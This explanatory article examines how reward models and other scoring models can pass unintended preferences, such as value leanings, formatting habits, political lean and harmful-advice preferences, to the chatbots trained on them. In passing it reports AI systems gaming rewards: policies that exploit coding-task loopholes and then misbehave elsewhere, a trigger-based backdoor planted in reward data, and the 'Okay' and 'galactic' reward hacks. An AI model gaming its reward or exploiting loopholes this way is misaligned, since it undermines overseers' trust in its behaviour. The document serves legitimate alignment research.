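# How a Reward Model or Discriminator Can Pass Its Own Preferences to the Model It Trains

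## What the hypothesis says and how one model trains another

Many AI systems, including chatbots, are trained partly on scores from another trained model. The most common scoring model is the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number meant to represent how much a person would like that answer. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores. But the reward model is also a neural network, and it may give high scores to things nobody meant it to favour. The hypothesis is that training on these scores can give the main model the same preference, and that it can last, perhaps even as something like a drive.

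*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every one-token answer in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The model built on Google's language model Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later traced this difference to Gemma and Llama themselves.

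This is harmless by itself. It matters if a chatbot trained on the Gemma-based scores starts talking more about love than it otherwise would in conversations unrelated to one-word superlatives. Whether that can happen depends on how the training works.

### How comparisons become scores and scores become behaviour

The chain starts with a base model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are random at first, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of that text for Llama 3 as more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written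 by people or by a stronger model. Either the pretrained model or the fine-tuned one can serve as the base model for the later steps.

The next step is to collect comparisons between responses. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. A human labeller marks the polite response as better, though another AI often does this job. Nobody can label every answer a model will produce during training, so developers collect a limited number of these pairs, perhaps a hundred thousand, and train a reward model to predict the labellers' choices.

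They do not build the reward model from nothing. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the usual method. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into some 50,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary; developers swap that layer for one that turns the same internal state into a single number. Everything underneath stays, and with it whatever the model had absorbed in pretraining about which words and ideas go together. They then fit the result to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of choices between two options:

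loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that a labeller would pick the response marked "better". Suppose the reward model scores the courteous reply at 1.2 and the curt one at 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters to increase the difference in favour of the courteous reply. Once the difference reaches 3, the loss is down to 0.05 and this pair has little further effect on the parameters.

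Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result. Zeng and colleagues point out that, in general, many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. The formula also doesn't capture why one response is better. The courteous reply is longer than the curt one, contains a template, and includes the word "apologize". Rewarding any of these features will lower the loss if the feature matches the labellers' choices often enough. The data don't directly constrain the scores for kinds of answers that nobody compared. Those scores depend on how the reward model generalizes, and so partly on the base model.

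The main model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over a great many prompts. When the reward model stands in for human judges, the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the policy learns from its own answers instead of someone else's. Zeng and colleagues see this as part of the reason RLHF outperforms imitation, because the policy can find good answers that go beyond the examples. The policy can also produce answers unlike any that labellers compared, and the reward model's scores for those are extrapolations.

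Developers therefore keep it on a leash. The KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity that training maximizes is

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price. An answer that has become ten times as probable under the policy as it was under the starting model costs β × log 10, or about 2.3β points of score. A large β holds the policy near its start, and a small one lets the scores dominate. In the ideal solution each answer's starting probability gets multiplied by an exponential function of its score, which is why even a modest, steady difference in score can matter.

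### Other scorers, and a method that does without one

A "scorer" is any trained model whose output serves as the training signal for another model. A judge is a scorer that writes text. Developers give a language model a set of criteria in a prompt, or fine-tune it to judge answers, and it returns a grade or picks the better of two answers. Its preferences can come from the wording of the prompt as well as from its parameters.

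A discriminator learns to distinguish expert examples from the policy's own output, and the policy earns reward for output that the discriminator classifies as expert. Zeng and colleagues include a version for language models, called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so the criteria for earning reward change as the policy improves. The discriminator's training data doesn't label which answers are good, so it can use any feature that separates the expert examples from the policy's output.

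A value network, or critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a given state, which for a chatbot is a partly written answer. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, relies on a critic to divide credit among tokens. It reinforces a token if the outcome was better than the critic predicted and discourages it if the outcome was worse. The final score comes from elsewhere, but the critic's errors affect which tokens get credit.

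Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer counts as good or bad only relative to the others in its group. It still needs scores from a reward model, a judge or a program that checks answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, it uses β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. DPO is a useful point of comparison because it has no separate scorer whose preferences could pass to the policy. If an AI judge supplied the comparisons, however, the judge's preferences can still reach the policy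 through them.

### Three links, each of which can break

The hypothesis holds only if three things are true. The scorer must acquire a preference that its designers did not ask for, training on its scores must move the policy towards that preference, and the policy must generalize this shift to cases the scorer did not score.

A scorer's "preference" is a stable tendency to score responses with some feature higher, other things equal. The term does not imply feelings or plans. Such tendencies are easy to find in weak reward models. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a model of about 7 billion parameters and found that it scored a correct answer about the capital of France higher with "Thank you. No problem!" attached. Web addresses lowered the score. A reader of the post then searched the public dataset behind the model and found 940 pairs in which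 a web address appeared only in the response that labellers rejected, and 199 in which one appeared only in the response they preferred. The preference against web addresses was therefore an accident of the labels. The post's author considers the model a poor one, though, and would not expect such silly preferences in a leading lab's model.

More training data can weaken this link. In Christian and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and about 100,000 comparisons removed much of it, at least for the values the experimenters tracked.

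A policy can pick up a scorer's preference only weakly even when that preference is strong. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), experimenters added comparisons to the training data so that a reward model would score a distinctive kind of answer higher whenever a trigger document accompanied the question. The trigger raised the score by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding effects in the policies trained on those scores were only about 0.08 and 0.12, roughly 17 to 23 percent as large. The paper calls reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission channel" and regards the loss as consistent with the KL penalty. These percentages may understate the transfer of preferences that bear on every answer, since a preference that depends on a trigger has fewer chances to be reinforced. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses the same step theoretically, starting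 from a systematic shift in raters' choices. The shift can enter the reward model and change the relative odds of different responses, but its size in real systems has not been measured. Transfer can also fail because the scorer only ranks what the policy produces, so a preference cannot be reinforced if the policy never produces the favoured kind of answer.

A trained model's behavior is hardest to predict outside the cases that were scored. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, in which an agent in a video game was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still went to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the source of the experiment, explains that the agent's skill at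 getting through levels generalized, but the goal of collecting coins did not. The rewards in training were correct, but they did not determine what the agent would do elsewhere.

The same holds for biased rewards. A policy might apply a slight preference far beyond the scored cases, or it might learn something narrower, such as answering "Love" only to one-word questions. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarizes a 2025 result from Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. This is evidence that learned behavior can spread widely, but not that a scorer's preference would, since the misbehavior began with the loopholes.

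### Shorter routes to the same trait

If a chatbot favours some theme unusually strongly, the preference may come from the scorer or directly from the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama as plain language models, before they were made into reward models. A Gemma-based policy trained with a Gemma-based scorer could therefore favour love for either reason or both, and its answers alone would not show which. A Llama-based policy trained with a Gemma-based scorer would be more informative, because a preference for love would be less likely to come from the policy's own pretraining.

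The policy can also learn a preference for the theme directly, by imitation. If the people or the stronger model that wrote the example answers favored the theme, the policy copies that preference during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no score.

Alternatively, the developers may have asked for the wrong thing. If a company rewards long answers and gets long answers, there is no hidden preference to discover. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the established name "specification gaming" for cases where the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee. It distinguishes these from goal misgeneralization, where the specification is right but the system still pursues the wrong goal in new situations, as in the coin example.

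A scorer's preference also differs from a blind spot that the policy exploits. The LessWrong post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* compares such exploitation to searching for the image that an image classifier rates as most dog-like, which turns out not to be a picture of a dog. Those scoring errors occur on unusual outputs that a policy reaches only by optimizing hard. A scorer's preference affects how it scores ordinary answers, and it can influence the policy from the start of training.

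The distinction between this effect and a wrongly specified reward is less clear, because it depends on what counts as the specification. The scorer's output is the policy's reward, so if the scorer has a slant, the reward is wrong. But the developers specified a set of comparisons and a loss function, and both may have been correct.

### Inner alignment, one model earlier

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divided the problem of getting AI to do what people intend into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and the programmers' intentions. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective that the trained model itself pursues, if it pursues one. Under this division, a learned reward model is part of the training objective, so a slanted reward model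 is an outer alignment problem.

The hypothesis applies the inner alignment question to the reward model, which may have learned what its comparisons were meant to teach or something that merely agreed with it on the training pairs. A commenter on *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* interprets reward-model errors as an inner alignment failure in the reward model's training, and adds that people use "inner" and "outer" to mean different things. Hubinger and colleagues come close to the idea in two places. They observe that a learned model of an objective remains underdetermined outside its training data. They also discuss whether a training process could inspect a model's insides for hidden faults, and remark that such a process might itself need training, with "the same problem at this second layer".

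The extension is loose, because the 2019 paper treats inner alignment as a problem only for trained models that are themselves optimizers, and a reward model that favors "Love" need not be one. (The post on reward model hacking does raise the possibility that a reward model reliable in every situation would have to contain its own planner.) But the worry that good performance in training doesn't show what a model has learned applies to reward models too.

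### Bias, disposition and goal

The word "drive" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the scores are biased, so that answers with some feature score higher, other things equal. Researchers can test this by scoring pairs of answers, without training a policy. The Love and Freedom result establishes only this weakest kind of claim.

A claim about a disposition means that the policy, which is the trained model, tends towards some outcome across many contexts, including contexts unlike those in its training. To support such a claim, one has to test the policy in those unfamiliar contexts. "Drive" is a fair word from this point on, and it doesn't imply any view of what goes on inside the model.

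The strongest claim is that the policy has a goal and plans how to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle, as designed, but doesn't search for ways to do it. So whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works internally, and behaviour that serves some end is not enough to establish it.

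A model's behaviour in training also does not show which goal it would have if it were a planner. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. Heading for the exit and heading for the arrow look identical in those mazes. They can be told apart only in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere in the middle.

The distinction matters in practice because greater capability affects a goal and a habit differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a systematically biased reward model. Improving that policy's ability to predict the consequences of its actions may make it more harmful, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

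## How a reward model acquires a preference its labels did not teach

The comparisons used to train a reward model determine only some of its scores. The rest depend on the language model it started as, on features that happened to accompany the answers labellers chose, and on how far what it learns about one subject generalizes to others. Experiments have found unintended preferences from each of these sources, and in one well-known case it is still unclear which one is responsible.

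### Values left over from the base model

The result about "Love" and "Freedom" came from exhaustive token search, which scores and ranks every token in the vocabulary. Because the search doesn't rely on sampling, the top and bottom of the list are provably the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers. The method covers only very short answers.

The 2025 paper that introduced the search found that the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how ten reward models ranked tokens. Christian and colleagues then looked for a pattern in these differences. They took ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Six came from versions of Llama 3 and four from Gemma 2. They took the answers from a dictionary, compiled and validated by psychologists, that sorts words into agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"),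 and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They gave each model 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the Gemma-based models were not simply giving the word "love" a high score wherever it appeared.

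The effect size, a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, means that the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which training would push a policy toward. On average, five of the top ten tokens for the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

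A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so those three may reflect preferences for words more than for values.

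To trace the difference back to the language models themselves, Gemma and Llama, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as the answer. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

They also compared the two families over the whole vocabulary, using a trick from the mathematics of RLHF. The exponential rule that links scores to the ideal policy also works backwards. For any two language models, one can calculate the scores that would have turned the first into the second:

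implied score = β × log( p₂ / p₁ ) + a constant

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer. Used raw, this formula puts junk at the top of the list. A meaningless token with a probability of one in ten trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other has a huge ratio, although neither model would ever produce it. So they weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

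weighted difference = ½ (p₁ + p₂) × (log p₂ − log p₁)

If a word has a probability of 0.05 under the first model and 0.30 under the second, its weighted difference is 0.175 × 1.79, or about 0.31. The junk token's weighted difference is a few billionths. As a check, the experimenters fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked all ten highest.

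When applied to the step from Gemma to Llama, it ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to widen as the models got larger, so using a bigger base model does not solve the problem.

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from small versions of Llama and Gemma and used the same comparisons and settings for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and drew subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from a much larger one.

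In the run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start. Then the Gemma-based model began to score words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model began to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The comparisons evidently contained some information about these values, which brought the two models' scores closer together. The scores stopped converging about a third of the way through the run, and a gap remained.

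The figure of about 100,000 comparisons for removing much of the gap is rough and applies to one pair of base models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and it remained after 106,000. The gap between Gemma and Llama was also striking in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values, but no experiment has isolated that effect.

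All of this evidence concerns scores for words. Christian and colleagues write that the bias appears in the behaviour of language models trained on such scores, but they measured which tokens the reward models rank highest and did not train a policy. The 2025 paper did search for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found the same broad pattern, so single words are probably not a special case. These results don't show whether the preference affects longer text, such as a 300-word answer about tax law. The policy can also get preferences from its base model, because the KL penalty keeps it close to that model.

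### Features that accompany good answers

Even a reward model that inherited no preferences could learn strange ones from features that the chosen answers often share, as in the example of the courteous email. Length is an obvious candidate, because thorough answers tend to be long and length is much easier to detect than thoroughness.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted features of this kind in four preference datasets. In about 50,000 conversations that users of the website Chatbot Arena judged, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In a dataset that OpenAI's GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. Humans and GPT-4 both tended to prefer bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

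These counts don't show that a feature caused the choice, because the longer answers may have been better. So the experimenters built matched pairs by taking answers that contained a feature and removing only that feature. A scorer with no preference for the feature should pick the original about half the time. For each feature, the table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in which the original won, with ties counted as half.

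| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |

All three reward models in the table are based on Llama 3 at the same size, 8 billion parameters, yet one scores responses with links higher and another scores them lower. The base model can't explain that difference, so it must come from the data or the training method. OffsetBias's developers made it from FsfairX with data meant to remove several known biases. Formatting was not one of those biases, and the preference for lists grew stronger.

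The most direct evidence comes from experiments that plant a feature in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the version with a list in 51 percent of matched pairs. Then they added comparisons in which only the preferred answer contained a list. The figure rose to 71.5 percent when these made up 0.14 percent of the data, on the order of a hundred pairs, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. Adding the same 0.7 percent for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. A preference shown in about one comparison in 150 was enough to make the reward model strongly favour the feature when nothing else distinguished the answers.

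The starting figure of 57.5 for bold is odd, since a model that had seen no bold text in its comparisons should have been near 50. The difference may be left over from Llama, but with 200 pairs it is only about two standard errors.

Formatting is fairly harmless, but flattery and vagueness are less so. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, along with length, list structure and jargon. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on the same public dataset then scored the same pairs.

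The reward models preferred the version with list structure 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at around 15 percent, because people liked the lists too. A reward model's strong preference is therefore not always an error, and checking whether it is one requires a human baseline.

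People chose the flattering answer about 50 percent of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. Three commercial language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found imbalances that matched the models' preferences. When only one of two answers had list structure, labellers had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, a small imbalance compared with the reward models' large errors on that feature. Averaged over the features, the presence of a feature in the rewritten pairs correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers think the models amplify small accidental imbalances in the data. That fits the planting experiment, but the base models may also have contributed,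 since this study did not control for them.

Adding comparisons in which the rejected answer carried the unwanted feature reduced the bias on average. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, and the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent because the models already chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and the extra data widened that gap.

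### A political lean from true and false sentences

A reward model's preference for lists or jargon can be traced to a feature in the data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports a preference that is much harder to trace.

The experimenters first tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, which GPT-3.5 had written in matched left-leaning and right-leaning versions. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. That preference could easily have come from the labellers, since people prefer one response to another for many reasons. So the experimenters trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones.

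The data came from four sources: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims about entities in Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. MIT News' article *Study* gives two examples, a true statement that the British Museum is in London and a false one that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The base models were three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data. Fulay and colleagues trained all twelve combinations of dataset and model size, each on five different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Because the combinations share base models and datasets, their results are not independent.

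The left lean was strong on labour unions, climate and energy. On taxes, however, the reward models tended to score the right-leaning statement higher, and those trained on facts did the same on the death penalty. A reward model that had simply learned "left is good" would not produce this pattern.

The experimenters removed the political content they found in the datasets before training the models that gave the result above. This content made up about 2 percent of one dataset and under 1 percent of the others, and it included 35 science questions about climate change.

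Style was another possible cause of the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could connect them through that word. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model whose only input is runs of three words. On the dataset of facts written by language models, it showed a similar lean, so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models, and the researchers left the cause open.

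The work on Gemma and Llama would suggest that the reward model inherited the preference from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from six training datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every one. The ratio was 2.55 to 1 in the Pile, the dataset used to pretrain Pythia. They also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the positions models gave when asked, and found an average correlation of 0.88 across models.

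The support is weak for Pythia. The correlation was 0.66, but its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. The Pythia model in that study also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, whereas the reward models built on smaller Pythias favoured the left-leaning side on immigration. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models leaned right and moved left with fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues stress that their correlations do not show what would happen if someone changed the data.

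Another possibility is that training on facts creates the lean, because the base model already associates factual writing with certain political positions. Training the reward model to score true sentences higher would then also raise its scores for those positions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show a similar effect in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on defensible answers about economics that leaned left or right, and its positions on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted the same way. But their economics answers already had a political slant, unlike the sentence about the Danube.

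*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed language models' scores on a popular political quiz, and that it made no particular difference whether the fine-tuning data were political. Some of the change may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning itself.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean found in many studies of chatbots may come from tests that force a choice, because a chatbot that would otherwise give balanced answers must pick a side. This objection applies only partly to reward models, since they can't decline to give a score. But the political pairs contained no balanced statement, and a reward model might score a balanced answer above both partisan ones. If so, training a chatbot with that reward model would produce balanced answers, and the lean would hardly matter.

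Training the same Pythia models with the labels reversed, so that falsehoods earn the higher score, would separate the two main explanations. If the models still lean left, the lean was there before this training and the facts did little to cause it. If they lean right instead, the cause is the base model's own association between truth and politics.

### When a lesson about one subject spreads to others

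In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on something harmful in one narrow area produces harmful behaviour in many others, is called emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

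One proposed reason is that the broad lesson is simpler. According to work summarized in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but learning to misbehave broadly fits the training data better for the same size of change to the model's parameters.

Puri and Prakash tested whether reward models are open to the same effect. They started with two strong public reward models from the developer Skywork, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. Skywork had already trained both on 26 million comparisons, more than 200 times as many as in the largest controlled run on Gemma and Llama. Puri and Prakash then trained them further on just 1,000 comparisons, all medical or all financial, in which the harmful answer was labeled "better".

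The harmful answers are calm and plausible. In one example, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever, and the answer says there is usually no need to hurry to a doctor. The users state no belief or plan, so the harmful answers cannot flatter them by agreeing. About half the harmful answers advise doing something dangerous, and the rest advise skipping something necessary. The harmful and sound answers are similar in length. For testing, the experimenters used 799 new pairs from eight fields of advice. They had a different language model write these pairs so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing the first language model's style.

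Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model preferred the sound answer in every one of these pairs. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0 percent of pairs from the seven other fields, and it did so in 97.3 percent after the financial training. (Some of the paper's tables give slightly lower totals for the financial version, but the figures for the separate fields average to the higher one.) The medically trained model preferred the harmful answer in every pair about home safety but in only 55 percent of pairs about relationships. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly.

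The change showed up only slightly on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the best of several answers. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model, at 77.9. On the benchmark's safety questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 percent to 89.8 percent after the financial training and 85.3 percent after the medical training. So the models had learned something closer to a preference for confident bad advice, which the benchmark contains little of, and had not come to favour every kind of harm.

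Further training on any subject might disturb a reward model. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a third version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled "better". This version preferred harmful advice in 9.5 percent of the test pairs, far less often than the others. The polite answers were also longer and vaguer than the answers they were paired with, and they hedged more, as did the harmful answers in the test set, which may explain the 9.5 percent.

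Some of the spread could come from reversing a strong preference, regardless of its subject, and the politeness control does not rule this out. The original model had almost no preference about politeness, whereas the harmful labels contradicted one of its strongest preferences. A control that reversed an equally strong preference on a harmless subject, such as correct spelling, would help test this.

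The scores themselves give an idea of what happened inside. A reward model reads its score from the last token of the answer, where the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The final layer has its own list of numbers, w, and the score is the product of the two:

score = (length of w) × (length of h) × cos(angle between them)

An angle below 90 degrees gives a positive score and a larger one gives a negative score. Training barely changed either length, or the direction of w, so only the angles matter. Multiplying out the averages that the paper reports for the Llama-based model gives these scores:

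| Version | Prefers the harmful answer | Average score, sound answers | Average score, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Trained on politeness | 9.5% | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 97.6% | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Most of the movement is in the sound answers, whose average score falls from 30 to about zero in every version, including the polite one. Puri and Prakash call this compression. The internal states for sound and harmful answers to the same question start 27.6 degrees apart and end about 4 degrees apart, whatever the training was about. Only training on the harmful data also turns the states for harmful answers slightly towards w, until they are a little over one degree closer to it than the states for sound answers.

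The compression came before the reversal, which fits the paper's title. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference in angle to w had shrunk by 70 percent, but the model still preferred sound advice in over 90 percent of pairs. Its preference reversed later, when only a small difference remained. It is unknown whether the reversal requires the compression. A language model trained with DPO on the same pairs came to prefer the harmful answers without any compression, and its internal states for the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

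The resulting preference is broad but weak. The original model favored sound advice over harmful advice by 37 points, while the retrained models favored harmful advice by about 3.

The preference for harmful answers was also weaker when prompts did not ask for practical advice. On 800 pairs built around eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17 percent of cases after medical training and 37 percent after financial training. Most of those cases came from the questions closest to a request for advice. The rates were 69 and 90 percent on a question about a husband, 21 and 68 percent on one about making a quick buck, and 0 and 3 percent on one about historical figures. The Qwen-based model preferred the harmful answer more often, in 24 and 51 percent of cases overall.

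Findings about emergent misalignment in general call for some caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a language model trained on risky financial advice. A few dozen examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and even protect against its return. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. Puri and Prakash kept their training answers within 10 percent of each other in length, so length probably does not explain their main result. However, they ran almost every version only once, and both reward models came from the same developer.

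They also tested the language models from which the two reward models had been built on the same 1,000 pairs. Language models don't output a score, so they checked which answer each model assigned a higher probability, adjusting for length. The original Llama model favoured the harmful answer in 24.8 percent of pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers raised this to about 55 percent and DPO to about 70 percent, still well below the reward model. The Qwen language model never exceeded 50 percent. Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because reward models are trained to rank answers, while language models aren't trained so that their probabilities judge the quality of advice.

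The language models' written answers are more relevant to whether such a preference would reach a chatbot. After supervised fine-tuning, between 1.2 and 8 percent of their answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. After DPO, none of 800 were, even though the Llama version now ranked harmful advice above sound advice most of the time. A model can evidently rank bad answers above good ones without writing bad answers itself. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on any of their altered reward models, so the danger to models trained with them is, as they say, an inference.

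## How a small difference in score becomes a habit

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two ordinary reward models, one for counselling chatbot replies and one for short stories. Over 200 training steps, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 percent. By the end of the short-story run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

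A reward model fitted to psychologists' choices probably doesn't give a large bonus for "Okay", but the mathematics of training shows that a small bonus can be enough to make the word a habit.

### From a bonus to a frequency

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y, π(y) its new probability and r(y) its score. With the KL penalty, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

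where the new probabilities must sum to 1. A slight increase in π(y) gains r(y) and costs β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would improve the total. Setting the net gain equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

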